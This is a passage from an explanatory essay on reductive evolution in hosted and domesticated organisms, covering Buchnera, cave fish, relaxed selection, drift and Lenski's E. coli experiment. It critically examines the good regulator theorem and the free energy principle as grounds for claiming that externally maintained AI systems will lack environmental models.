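# Reductive evolution in organisms maintained by hosts or keepers, and what it implies for AI systems

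## What reductive evolution is, and what it means to sense or model an environment

Reductive evolution is the evolutionary loss of genes, organs or capacities that an ancestor had. The bacterium *Buchnera aphidicola*, a well-studied example, has lived inside the cells of aphids, small sap-sucking insects, for an estimated 80 to 200 million years. In that time it has lost nearly all the genes its free-living relatives use to detect changes around them. *Genomic analysis of the regulatory elements* (Brinza, Calevro and Charles, 2013) examined the DNA of strains from five aphid species and found no two-component sensors, the paired proteins that many bacteria use to pick up an outside signal and pass it on to their genes.

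Some cave-dwelling fish and crayfish have lost their eyes, and several domestic animals have smaller brains than their wild relatives. One could argue from such losses that a system maintained by others need not build or keep a rich model of its environment, and that this applies to AI systems because people power and repair them. Whether the argument holds depends on why each capacity was lost and whether it involved a model at all.

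### Genes, selection and chance

A gene is a stretch of DNA that in most cases specifies a protein, and a genome is all the DNA of an organism. Humans have about 19,000 protein-coding genes and most bacteria have a few thousand, according to the American Society for Microbiology's *Why Some Bacteria Evolve Reduced Genomes* (2025). *Deep Sequencing of the Transcriptomes of Soybean Aphid and Associated Endosymbionts* reports that one *Buchnera* strain has 583, and that its genome is 14% the size of that of a free-living relative, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. A mutation is a change in the DNA, such as a copying error that swaps one letter for another or drops thousands of letters in a row.

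Amphipods are small shrimp-like crustaceans whose spines make them awkward for fish to eat. Where fish hunt, amphipods with good spines leave more young than those without, so the gene variants behind good spines spread by natural selection. Once nearly every amphipod has good spines, selection mostly keeps them that way, because mutations that stunt the spines tend to disappear when fish eat their carriers. Biologists call this purifying selection. Where there are no fish, as in two of the springs studied in *Patterns in antipredator armature reduction and maintenance in isolated spring populations*, fish no longer remove these mutations, which can then stay in the population. This is relaxed selection, the weakening or end of the selection that used to remove mutations damaging a trait.

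Relaxed selection is easy to confuse with selection for loss, which favours individuals that lack the trait. Spines protect dragonfly larvae against fish, but when experimenters shortened the spines, predatory larvae of another dragonfly family caught fewer of the larvae. Armour can also slow growth. Young freshwater sticklebacks grow faster if they have fewer bony plates. So once predatory fish have gone, spines may become harmful rather than just useless.

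That difference affects how fast a trait disappears. A trait should shrink quickly under selection for loss, but under relaxed selection mutations degrade it slowly and a useless remnant can last for many generations, as *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* explains for behaviour. Among arthropods that no longer reproduce sexually, females appear to have lost more of their sexual traits than males, probably because the traits still reduce females' fitness, while males are so rare that selection hardly acts on theirs.

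Selection can also relax by degrees, and geneticists can measure how much. Some mutations in a gene change the protein, while others are silent. Purifying selection removes many of the protein-changing ones, so they accumulate more slowly. The ratio dN/dS divides the rate of protein-changing mutations by the rate of silent ones, each counted per site where such a mutation could occur. A ratio near 1 is expected if changes to the protein don't affect fitness, and a ratio well below 1 suggests purifying selection. *Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* reports that in plants that had lost their flower colour, the ratio for two pigment genes was roughly twice that in their coloured relatives but still below 1. This indicates that selection on those genes had weakened but not ended.

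Genes can also decay through genetic drift, which is chance change in the frequency of gene variants. If ten amphipods colonise a new spring and only one carries a certain variant, a single accident can remove that variant, however useful it is. Drift is strongest in populations with a small effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would drift as much as the real one. *N*ₑ can be far smaller than the actual number of individuals. With *M* breeding males and *F* breeding females, it is about 4*MF*/(*M* + *F*), so a herd of 1,000 cows and 5 bulls drifts about as much as an idealised population of 20.

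As a rough rule, selection reliably removes a harmful mutation only if *s*, the fraction by which the mutation reduces its carriers' offspring, is well above 1/*N*ₑ. A mutation with *s* = 0.001 is very likely to disappear from a population with an *N*ₑ of a million. In the herd, where 1/*N*ₑ is 0.05, whether it spreads or disappears is mostly chance. A small population can therefore lose genes that are still useful, even if selection on them has not relaxed. The American Society for Microbiology describes a computational model that explains *Buchnera*'s reduced genome by a smaller population and a higher mutation rate after the bacterium moved into its host.

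A small genome also doesn't prove that an organism has a host or keeper. Bacteria of the SAR11 group have small genomes, but they live free in the open ocean in enormous numbers. The usual explanation is that selection favored the loss of DNA, because a cell with less DNA to copy needs less nitrogen and phosphorus, which are scarce there.

Pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, complicates this. It can preserve a gene after one of its uses has ended, and Brinza and colleagues found that the genes *Buchnera* has kept are disproportionately ones with several functions. It can also cause an organism to lose a harmless trait. If a variant improves an animal's sense of taste but also shrinks its eyes, selection for taste will shrink the eyes.

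A decaying gene remains for a while as a pseudogene, a recognisable stretch of DNA that no longer works. The gene *metR*, which helps regulate production of the amino acid methionine, is intact in one of the five *Buchnera* strains, a pseudogene in another and absent from the remaining three.

### What a host or keeper supplies

External maintenance means that a host or keeper supplies things an organism would otherwise have to secure for itself. It has separate parts, and few organisms receive all of them. The table compares *Buchnera* with a cave fish, a farm animal and an adult *Sacculina*, a barnacle relative that lives on crabs and draws food from them through root-like threads.

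| | *Buchnera* | Adult *Sacculina* | Cave fish | Farm animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Host | Host | Finds its own | Keeper |
| Stable conditions | Host, within limits | Host, in part | The cave, with no keeper | Keeper, in part |
| Protection | Host | Host, in part | Its own | Keeper |
| Repair | Host, in part | Its own | Its own | Its own, plus veterinary care |
| Reproduction | Divides by itself; the mother aphid passes it to her young | Its own; larvae must find a new host | Its own | Keeper often chooses the mates |

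The inside of an aphid is steadier than a pond, but it is not constant. Aphids live on plant sap, and the amino acids in sap vary between day and night, so *Multimodal dynamic response of the Buchnera aphidicola pLeu plasmid* examines how far the aphid and its bacterium, *Buchnera*, can together adjust to these changes. *Buchnera* makes essential amino acids that the sap lacks, and the aphid provides other amino acids and basic metabolites that *Buchnera* can no longer make.

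When an organism loses a capacity, its host does not always make up for the loss. The aphid does make up for one of *Buchnera*'s losses. *Buchnera* has no genes for making phospholipids, the main material of its membrane, so it must either take them from the aphid or make them with the aphid's enzymes, according to *Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (2001). But *Buchnera* also lacks *recA*, a central gene for repairing DNA, and has only incomplete sets of genes for two other repair systems, which seems to leave it worse at repairing DNA.

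*Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* lists food, climate control, protection from predators and veterinary care among the things keepers provide for domestic animals. It also describes a case in which this care may have relaxed selection. Domestic geese have accumulated many protein-changing mutations in genes for oxygen transport, and one proposed reason is that they no longer need to fly well.

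Unlike the other three, the cave fish has no keeper. It must find food, avoid injury and breed unaided, often where food is scarce. Its eyes became useless because there was no light, not because a keeper took over their function. Cave animals are therefore evidence about the effects of disuse, and only indirectly about maintenance by others.

### Sensing and modelling

Sensing means detecting the current state of the surroundings and responding to it. For example, when a sugar binds to a bacterium's receptor, the receptor changes shape and starts a chain of reactions inside the cell that turns on the genes for taking up the sugar. When the sugar runs out, the receptor returns to its original shape and the genes turn off. This mechanism carries no information about when sugar will next arrive.

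An environmental model is internal structure that carries information about how the surroundings change, and so supports prediction beyond the present signal. It need not be a picture or a map, or involve a brain. A circadian clock, an internal oscillator with a period of about a day, meets the definition. In cyanobacteria, which live by photosynthesis, the core of the clock consists of three proteins, one of which gains and sheds phosphate groups in a cycle of roughly 24 hours that continues in the dark. Schmelling and Axmann (2018), in *Computational modelling unravels the precise clockwork of cyanobacteria*, describe such clocks as a form of gene regulation that anticipates recurring changes. A cell with a clock can begin to protect itself against ultraviolet before dawn, while a cell that only responds to light begins once the ultraviolet has arrived. *Perfecting the Life Clock* counts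 this early start as a survival advantage.

Competition experiments support the idea that the clock's period is information about the outside world. According to *Spectres of Clock Evolution*, when researchers grew cyanobacterial strains with different internal periods together, the strain whose period best matched the light-dark cycle always won.

At night, plants live on starch stored during the day, and they use a prediction of this kind to ration it. They adjust how fast they break it down so that it runs out around the dawn they anticipate (*Time to start taking time seriously* uses this example). The required rate is the starch remaining divided by the hours until dawn. With 60 units left, a plant should use 5 units an hour if dawn is 12 hours away and 3.75 if it is 16 hours away. The clock can supply the number of hours, which a light receptor cannot do because it registers darkness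 all night.

An organism may therefore lose a sensor and keep its model of the environment, because the model runs without continuous input or because another sense can supply that input. A blind fish, for example, could still learn the layout of its pool by touch. An organism may also keep every sensor and have no real model. Missing receptors are thus good evidence about what an organism can sense, but much weaker evidence about whether it can predict.

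Sensing and modelling are not fully separate, though, because a biological clock needs correcting. A clock with a period of 24.5 hours falls half an hour further behind each day unless light resets it, and after 24 days it is 12 hours out, with dawn and dusk swapped. An organism that lost its last means of resetting the clock would soon have a useless predictor, and selection for accurate prediction would then relax. Losing a sensor can therefore lead to losing a model, but the loss of the model needs separate evidence.

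Clocks also keep incompatible processes in a cell, such as photosynthesis and nitrogen fixation, from happening at the same time, which need not depend on the time of day outside. A clock may survive in a sheltered organism for this reason, so its survival would not show that the organism still gains from predicting its surroundings.

### Early ideas about disuse

Charles Darwin thought that disuse itself shrank an organ and that offspring could inherit the shrinkage. In the *Origin of Species* (1859) he attributed the blindness of cave animals "wholly" to disuse, since he could not see how useless eyes would harm an animal in the dark; by the 1872 edition, as the comparison of texts at Darwin Online shows, he wrote only that the loss "may be attributed" to it. He allowed that selection had perhaps helped in moles, because eyes underground are prone to inflammation. In 1868 he added domestic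 rabbits. His large lop-eared animals weighed about two and a half times as much as wild ones, but their skulls held only 15% more, and he blamed generations of confinement in which the brain had little to do. The zoologist E. Ray Lankester, in *Degeneration* (1880), extended the subject from single organs to whole animals. He defined degeneration as change that adapts an organism to less varied and less complex conditions of life, and held that it tends to follow whenever "food and safety" become very easy to obtain, as they do for parasites. August Weismann, a zoologist at Freiburg, rejected Darwin's mechanism in a lecture of 1886, because worker ants have lost their wings yet leave no offspring to inherit the effects of disuse. He proposed instead that selection maintains every organ and that an organ decays once selection on it stops, which is close to what biologists now mean by relaxed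 selection. One of his examples also showed that an apparent loss can be an error of observation. He had cited the caecilians, burrowing amphibians, as animals that had lost their hearing, but withdrew the example in 1891 after better specimens revealed a complete and rather well-developed ear.

The evidence since then covers three groups: organisms that live in hosts, animals that live in caves, and animals that people keep and breed. For each group, we need to establish what was lost, what caused the loss, and whether the lost trait was a sensor, a model or neither. We can then ask whether any of those causes also acts on AI systems, which people build, train and keep running. This question draws on an older claim, the self-maintenance argument, that a system which keeps itself in existence must model its environment.

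## The argument from self-maintenance and its extension to AI systems

The self-maintenance argument holds that an organism must contain a model of its surroundings. An organism has to keep its temperature, water content and much else within narrow limits while its surroundings change, and without a model it would often respond wrongly and die. The argument rests mainly on two pieces of mathematics, the good regulator theorem of 1970 and the free energy principle of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, but neither proves enough to establish the conclusion.

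### The good regulator theorem

A regulator acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that designing a regulator requires building a model, which engineers had treated as only one of several methods. They inferred that the brain, insofar as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

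Their proof measures success by the entropy of the outcome, *H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes become more varied. For example, a greenhouse might be in a place where a third of the days are cold, a third mild and a third hot. If its controller heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and opens the vents on hot days, the greenhouse is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero. If the controller also opens the vents on half of the mild days, chosen at random, the greenhouse cools to 15°C on one day in six and the entropy rises to 0.65 bits.

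The general proof works the same way. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state of the system with actions that lead to different outcomes, it is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the action with the more common outcome. Several actions may lead to the same outcome, but a regulator that switches between them is needlessly complex. So the simplest optimal regulator has a single action *r* = *h*(*s*) for each state *s* of the system. In the theorem, "model" means only this function *h*.

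The greenhouse controller has such a function, because it turns on the heating when the weather is cold, does nothing when it is mild and opens the vents when it is hot. But the controller has no information about when the next cold day will come, so a system can satisfy the theorem by sensing alone. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that merely copies its input would count as a model, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about the system's state.

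Sensing can also look like foresight. In an example from Conant and Ashby, when ice-cold air blows over a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood has cooled. The cow responds before its blood cools, but it is responding to air that is already cold.

Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator does need a model. It must make the best possible decisions. It must receive some information early and have to store it, while storing as little as possible. Later information must then determine which of many possible tasks it faces. For example, a ship's navigator might see the weather chart at dawn but learn only at noon which port to make for. If the port were always the same, the navigator could write down one heading and forget the chart. Since it could be any port, the navigator has to remember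 whatever in the chart might matter for any of them. Under these conditions, the least information the regulator can store is equivalent to a probability distribution over the states of the system, given everything observed so far.

Self-maintenance is not one of these conditions. A machine that people power and repair could meet all of them, while an organism that feeds itself in very uniform surroundings might face too few different tasks to need a model.

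A more recent theorem comes closer to the self-maintenance argument because it covers systems that regulate their own internal state. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having a model of its environment. The observer first finds a set of acceptable combinations of system state and environment state that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. For each system state, the observer then lists the environment states that occur with it in the set. For a thermostat, the list might run from 19 to 20°C when the heater is on and from 20 to 21°C when it is off. The observer can treat each list as what the system "believes" in that state, and the theorem guarantees that these beliefs change consistently as new signals arrive.

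A doorstop also passes this test. It has only one state, so its list never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They also hold that the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system. Their proof that self-maintainers have models therefore uses "model" in a sense broad enough to include doorstops.

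### The free energy principle and its critics

Friston's principle starts from the fact that things persist. A thing lasts only while it stays within its characteristic range of states. A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water. The surprisal of a state is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of finding the thing in that state. If a fish spends 99.9% of its time in water, being in water has a surprisal of about 0.001 bits and being out of water about 10 bits. Persisting therefore means keeping surprisal low on average.

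To get from persistence to modelling, the principle separates a thing's internal states *μ* from the states *η* of its environment by a boundary *b*, called a Markov blanket, through which each influences the other. Friston, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, define a quantity called variational free energy, which in slightly simplified notation is

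*F* = *D*(*q*(*η*) ‖ *p*(*η* | *b*)) − log *p*(*μ*, *b*).

The last term is the surprisal. In the first term, *p*(*η* | *b*) is the actual probability of each state of the environment, given the state of the boundary. The other distribution, *q*, depends on the internal states, and one can think of it as what an observer could read from them, as from a gauge. *D* measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is zero if they match and positive otherwise, so free energy can never be lower than surprisal. A thing that minimises free energy stays in its usual states, and its internal states also come to match its surroundings, as if it were inferring what is outside.

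The words "as if" are important because Friston and colleagues stipulate that *D* vanishes, rather than discovering the match by examining organisms. Their reason, that a system is on average in its average state, is nearly a tautology, and they call the inference a "useful explanatory fiction".

Many things besides organisms persist in this way. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) defend the principle in *The Problem of Meaning*, but accept that it applies to swinging pendulums and to Watt governors, the spinning weights that hold a steam engine at a steady speed. Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, considers this a serious fault, because a theory that treats pendulums and people alike cannot distinguish a mechanism that stays stable from an organism that produces itself. Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, compares a thermostat with a weather-forecasting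 supercomputer. One can describe the thermostat as "predicting" a constant temperature and then making the prediction come true, whereas the supercomputer produces a signal now that approximates a different signal later. Byrnes thinks the word "prediction" loses nearly all its meaning if it covers both.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that pendulums engage only in "mere" active inference. An observer can describe two coupled pendulums as inferring each other's states, but neither can actively change its relation to its surroundings. In "adaptive" active inference, a system selects actions according to the free energy it expects in future states, as a simulated bacterium did when it learned to follow a chemical gradient. The difference is real, but a pendulum persists without expecting anything, so a system's expectations must come from something other than its persistence.

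*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023) nearly concedes the point. It argues that the principle is meant to be general, but treats active inference, the theory of agents with beliefs about the future, as inspired by the principle and not derived from it. On this view, the principle only links a thing's internal states to its environment over the same period. That link is not enough for an environmental model, which has to support prediction beyond the present signal.

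Researchers also dispute whether the model belongs to the system or to the scientist describing it. Meteorologists can describe a storm with a statistical model that the storm does not use. van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, argues that the models in the free energy principle should likewise be treated as the scientist's tools. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, answer that they do not confuse the model with what it describes, because their own model describes things that behave as if they had models. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, adds that such a description can be exact at a suitable scale. For example, an astronomer can describe the moon's motion exactly by treating it as a sphere, but someone landing there would need to know about the craters.

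This answers the charge of confusion but leaves the word "model" meaning very little. Ramstead and colleagues allow that, on one reading, anything coupled to another thing models it in a "very trivial sense". They also hold that the environment models the thing, because the boundary works the same in both directions, which would mean that a pond models its fish.

*Buchnera* models its aphid in the trivial sense that it persists inside it, and this would stay true however many genes it lost. We therefore cannot learn anything about models in this sense from evolutionary losses. The extension to AI needs models in the stronger sense of internal structure that supports prediction. Neither the 1970 theorem nor the free energy principle shows that every self-maintaining system has such structure, and an organism in perfectly uniform surroundings would have nothing to predict.

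### The extension to AI

Enactive cognitive science also bases mind on self-maintenance. In this tradition, the environment has meaning for an organism because the organism must keep producing itself or fall apart. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer attribute many claims that the enactive approach fits naturally with the free energy principle to misreadings of enactive concepts.

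Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply enactive criteria to large language models. They require an agent to sustain itself, to have norms that arise from doing so, and to be the source of its interaction with the environment. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three criteria. A language model depends on people for its existence and maintenance, does not decay if it acts badly, and gets its goals from a training process outside it. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that it is not an autonomous agent, but they do not conclude that it lacks a model of the world. They also criticise dismissive accounts of language models for ignoring what the systems can do.

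The full inference from external maintenance to missing models, as set out here, is a reconstruction that joins claims made by different people:

1. A system that keeps itself in existence must model its environment.
2. AI systems do not keep themselves in existence, because people build, power and repair them.
3. AI systems therefore lack one reason for having a model, namely that they need it to survive.
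4. When a host or keeper took over the upkeep of certain organisms, those organisms lost capacities they no longer needed, including models of their environment.
5. The causes of those losses also act on AI systems.
6. AI systems will therefore lack rich models of their environment.

Conant and Ashby accept something close to step 1 for brains, and Barandiaran and Almendros accept step 2 for language models. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" would accept something like step 6, but for different reasons.

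Steps 1 to 3 cannot support the conclusion by themselves. Even if everything that maintains itself must model, something that does not maintain itself may model too. For example, people do everything to keep the weather-forecasting supercomputer running, and it still models the atmosphere. Barandiaran and Almendros mention that someone in a nurse's care is in that respect a patient and not an agent, but a hospital patient can still know when the next meal is due.

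So the conclusion depends on steps 4 and 5. The biological cases are meant to show that once others maintain a system, whatever kept its model in place tends to disappear. *Buchnera* would not support step 4 if it had lost only sensors, or if it had lost its genes for reasons unrelated to its host's care. Even a clear case of a lost model would not establish step 5, because AI systems might have their models for reasons unrelated to upkeep.

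It also matters how strong a conclusion one draws. "Maintained systems don't need models" could mean any of the following.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintained systems need not develop a model | A maintained system that works without ever having had one | A proof that every maintained system needs one |
| Maintained systems need not keep a model they have | A lineage that lost its model after a host or keeper took over its upkeep, and survived | Evidence that such lineages die out when they lose their models, even under care |
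| Maintained systems will in fact lack a model | A cause that regularly removes models or stops them from forming | Maintained systems with rich models |

The prediction that a maintained system need not develop a model is true, as a doorstop shows, but it has little bearing on AI. Evolutionary losses bear most directly on whether systems need to keep their models, because every such loss starts from an ancestor that had the capacity. AI systems have no self-maintaining ancestors, so anyone who predicts that they will lack models has to explain why training would not produce one, or why later training would remove it. The weather computer also rules out the prediction that all maintained systems will lack models, so the prediction can at most describe a tendency or apply to particular kinds of system.

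Four checks help to decide what each biological case contributes:

1. Did a host or keeper really supply the upkeep? An aphid does so for *Buchnera*, but nobody does for a cave fish.
2. Was the lost thing a model or only a sensor? *Buchnera*'s missing two-component systems, for example, were only sensors.
3. Did relaxed selection cause the loss? A loss through genetic drift or selection for loss does not show that the organism had stopped needing what it lost.
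4. What was the selected function, and did it need a model? The selected function is whatever a host, a keeper or a training process still selects for. Aphids depend on *Buchnera* for amino acids, which it might supply without predicting much. A shepherd feeds and shelters a sheepdog but breeds from the dogs that best anticipate where the sheep will run, so selection for prediction can continue, or even grow stronger, after the dog has stopped finding its own food.

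## How to tell why an unused capacity was lost

Relaxed selection, selection for loss, pleiotropy and drift can all lead to the same loss. If a bacterial lineage has lived on glucose for thousands of generations and can no longer use ribose, another sugar, its ribose genes may have decayed because it did not need them (relaxed selection), or losing them may have saved materials (selection for loss). A mutation that sped up glucose uptake may have damaged them as a side effect (pleiotropy), or they may have been lost by chance although they were still useful (drift).

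Biologists who study such losses in the laboratory mostly contrast two explanations. One is mutation accumulation, in which the damaging mutations made no difference to growth in the current environment. The other is antagonistic pleiotropy, or a trade-off, in which the damaging mutations also improved that growth. Trade-offs in this sense include cases where growth improved because the organism stopped using resources to make proteins it didn't need, as Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski explain in *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity Despite Relaxed Selection in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*.

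### How long a loss should take

Suppose mutation disables each copy of a gene at a rate *u* of one in a million per generation. A population of *N* animals has 2*N* copies of the gene, so 2*Nu* newly disabled copies arise each generation. If losing the gene has no effect on fitness, each newly disabled copy has the same chance as any other copy of eventually replacing all the rest, which is 1/(2*N*). Disabled copies therefore take over at a rate of 2*Nu* × 1/(2*N*) = *u*. The average wait is a million generations, whatever the population size.

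If a disabled copy instead increases its carriers' number of offspring by a fraction *s*, its chance of taking over is about 2*s* and the rate becomes 4*Nsu*. With an advantage of 1% and an effective population of 1,000, the rate is 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or 0.00004 per generation, and the wait falls to 25,000 generations. The successful mutation then takes roughly another 1,500 generations to spread.

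A formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura covers harmful losses too. It gives the chance of taking over as (1 − e^(−2*s*))/(1 − e^(−4*Ns*)), where *s* is negative if the loss is harmful. These are the average waits for two population sizes:

| Effect of losing the gene on number of offspring | Wait in generations, *N* = 1,000 | Wait in generations, *N* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 25,000 | 440,000 |
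| 0.05% more | 430,000 | 950,000 |
| None | 1 million | 1 million |
| 0.05% fewer | 3.2 million | 1.05 million |
| 0.5% fewer | 24 trillion | 1.7 million |

Drift outweighs selection when a gene's advantage is below about 1/(2*N*), which is 0.05% in the larger population and 1% in the smaller one. The larger population will therefore almost never lose a gene that increases offspring by 0.5%, while the smaller one will lose it almost as fast as a useless gene.

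A trait can be lost quickly even if selection did not favour the loss, because many traits depend on more than one gene. If an eye needs 50 genes and a fault in any of them ruins it, neutral mutation should ruin the eye in about 20,000 generations, which is sooner than a single gene would be lost if its loss brought a 1% advantage.

### Reading the cause from a genome

Most losses happened long ago, so researchers have to work from the DNA of living animals. One tool is dN/dS, the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations, which should rise towards 1 when selection on a gene relaxes. But the ratio is an average over a lineage's whole history, so the same value can fit several different histories. In *A Splicing Mutation in mitfa is Involved in the Depigmentation of Cavefish*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated a ratio of 0.413 for the pigment genes of a cave loach and 0.215 for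 those of a surface relative. The cave loach's average would be 0.413 if selection had held the ratio at 0.215 and then stopped completely for the last quarter of the lineage's history, raising it to 1. It would also be 0.413 if selection had only weakened about halfway through, raising the ratio to 0.6, or if selection had been weaker all along.

Even a ratio of 1 would not show why a gene stopped working. Once a gene is dead, further mutations in it are neutral, whether the mutation that disabled it spread by chance or because it helped. Drift in a small population also raises the ratio, but across the whole genome, so researchers compare the unused genes with the rest. The ratio is also unreliable if there are too few silent mutations to divide by, or so many that later ones overwrote earlier ones. *Convergent Evolution in Amblyopsid Cavefishes and the Age of Eastern North American Subterranean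 Ecosystems* (Brownstein, Policarpo and colleagues, 2025) therefore excludes branches of the family tree with fewer than 0.01 silent mutations per site, and those where either kind of mutation reached 1 per site.

Another method is to count disabling mutations. Brownstein and colleagues searched the fishes' vision genes for lost start or stop signals, misplaced stop signals, insertions or deletions that garble the rest of the gene, and damage to the sites where cells splice a gene's message together. They classed truncated genes with none of these faults separately, because a gap in the data can look like a missing piece of a gene. A count can miss losses, because a gene that the animal no longer switches on may be intact, and a gene that has disappeared has no faults to count. Counts can also be inflated, because a gene that has stopped working keeps collecting disabling mutations that played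 no part in its loss.

If animals with and without a trait can still interbreed, researchers can cross them and map the stretches of DNA responsible for the difference. Suppose they cross a sighted fish with a blind one and find ten stretches that affect eye size. If selection favoured small eyes, nearly all of the blind parent's variants should shrink the eye. The same pattern can arise without selection, because random mutations are more likely to damage an eye than to enlarge it. If nine in ten mutations shrink the eye, all ten variants will shrink it in 35% of cases without selection, compared with one in 1,024 if mutations were equally likely to shrink or enlarge it. A mapped stretch also usually contains many genes, so this method cannot easily distinguish selection for small eyes from selection for another trait that the same stretch affects.

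Experimenters can avoid much of this guesswork by putting a single mutation into an otherwise unchanged organism and testing whether the mutation helps it. This is practical in bacteria, which also evolve fast enough for people to watch the loss happen.

### Twelve populations on glucose

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from nearly identical cells. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each culture into a fresh flask, in which glucose is the only food the original strain can use. The bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations so that it can revive ancestors and grow them in competition with their descendants. Each population ranges from about 5 million to 500 million cells, so drift is unlikely to spread harmful mutations.

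Some of the populations also lost part of their DNA repair and began to mutate about 100 times as fast. If neutral mutations in unused genes caused the losses, these mutator populations should have lost unused capacities much sooner than the others. If a trade-off caused them, the losses should have come early, when the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest, and most populations should have lost the same capacities.

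*Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) tested this over the first 20,000 generations. Cooper put the bacteria in plates with 95 different foods and a dye that changes colour when cells respire, and got usable readings for 64 foods. The populations' ability to use nine of the foods had declined in parallel by generation 2,000. This rose to sixteen foods by generation 10,000 and did not increase further by generation 20,000. Three populations had been mutators for most of that time, but they had not lost significantly more than the others. Cooper and Lenski published the result the same year and concluded that trade-offs were the main cause of the losses.

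The loss of ribose use fits this explanation best. By generation 2,000, at least 97% of the cells in every population could no longer use ribose. Cooper isolated seven new mutants that differed from the ancestor only in this loss, and all seven outgrew the ancestor on glucose, by 1.4% on average. But he also found that a mobile piece of DNA next to the ribose genes kept causing deletions, so that 5.4 cells in 100,000 lost the capacity each generation, at least 15 times the rate expected from ordinary single-letter mutations. At this rate, mutation alone would have affected only about a tenth of the cells by generation 2,000. Cooper attributed the loss to the high mutation rate, the small growth advantage, and more strongly beneficial mutations that happened to be in the same cells.

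The evidence about the other foods was much weaker. In *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution of Substrate Specificity*, Leiby and Marx (2014) repeated the dye test and found that it showed a decline even on glucose, although the bacteria had become about 70% fitter on it. The test also did not distinguish a population that had evolved the ability to live on citrate from populations that could not. Of 702 combinations of strain and food, 156 produced a dye reading without any growth. The parallel declines apparently occurred because the cultures had become worse at changing the colour of the dye.

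Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, in shaken cultures like those of the main experiment. At generation 20,000, growth on the various foods had improved in 165 cases and worsened in 99, even though the dye test had shown a decline on most of the foods. At generation 50,000, it had improved in 119 cases and worsened in 167, and most of the declines were in mutators. Five of the seven mutator strains grew worse on almost every alternative food, while the strains with normal mutation rates still improved in more cases (80) than they worsened (52).

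Many random mutations make a protein less stable, and cooling can partly compensate for that. When Leiby and Marx lowered the temperature from 37°C to 30°C, the mutators recovered growth in 35 of the 61 cases in which they had lost it completely, while the other strains recovered it in 6 of 23. The mutators of generation 20,000 were not unusually sensitive to temperature, so the sensitivity probably came from the accumulated mutations rather than from the faulty repair itself.

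They concluded that mutation accumulation was the main cause, but accepted that trade-offs explained a few losses, such as ribose. In *The Origins of Specialization* (2014), Cooper agreed that their growth measurements were more reliable than the dye and that both processes had shaped the bacteria. He also explained that the neutral losses took so long to appear because the ancestor acquires only about one mutation per thousand generations, or about 20 in 20,000 generations, spread over more than 4,000 genes. A mutator, by contrast, may have 500 to 2,000 mutations that change a protein by generation 50,000.

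An unused capacity can also survive while some of its genes decay. *E. coli* can grow with or without oxygen, but Lenski's flasks always contain oxygen. Grant and colleagues compared 227 genes that the bacteria use more with oxygen and 345 that they use more without it. In populations that had evolved high mutation rates, the first group had 333 mutations and the second had 836, as expected if selection on the unused genes had relaxed. Yet when Grant and colleagues grew evolved strains against the ancestor without oxygen, 23 of 31 outcompeted it, though the average advantage was statistically clear only at generation 10,000. Someone who looked only at the genomes would have wrongly concluded that the bacteria had become worse at growing without oxygen.

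Their explanation is that life with and without oxygen depends on closely connected genes, so selection for one helps preserve the other. They call this buttressing pleiotropy. They also describe a contrasting experiment with the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which forms tough spores when it starves. Over 6,000 generations without needing to form spores, it lost the ability. Most of the mutations responsible were in genes needed for making spores but not for growth.

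Mutation counts can also mislead in the opposite direction. In the populations with normal mutation rates, selection was favouring new versions of the genes for life with oxygen, so those genes had more mutations than the unused ones (38 against 21).

Digital organisms make it easier to find the cause of each loss. They are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, gaining energy for copying by performing calculations. In 2007 Elizabeth Ostrowski, Charles Ofria and Lenski used them to study how unused functions decay in an environment that rewarded only one calculation. Researchers can keep a full record of a program's ancestors, find the mutation that destroyed a function, and run the program with and without that mutation to see whether it was helpful, neutral or harmful when it arose. According to Grant and colleagues, work with digital organisms also suggests that buttressing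 is common when new functions evolve by building on old ones.

### Losing a prediction

Ribose use and growth without oxygen are not models of the environment, so their loss or survival is weak evidence about whether organisms lose the ability to predict. Two research groups have studied this question more directly, in bacteria that use one change in their surroundings to prepare for another.

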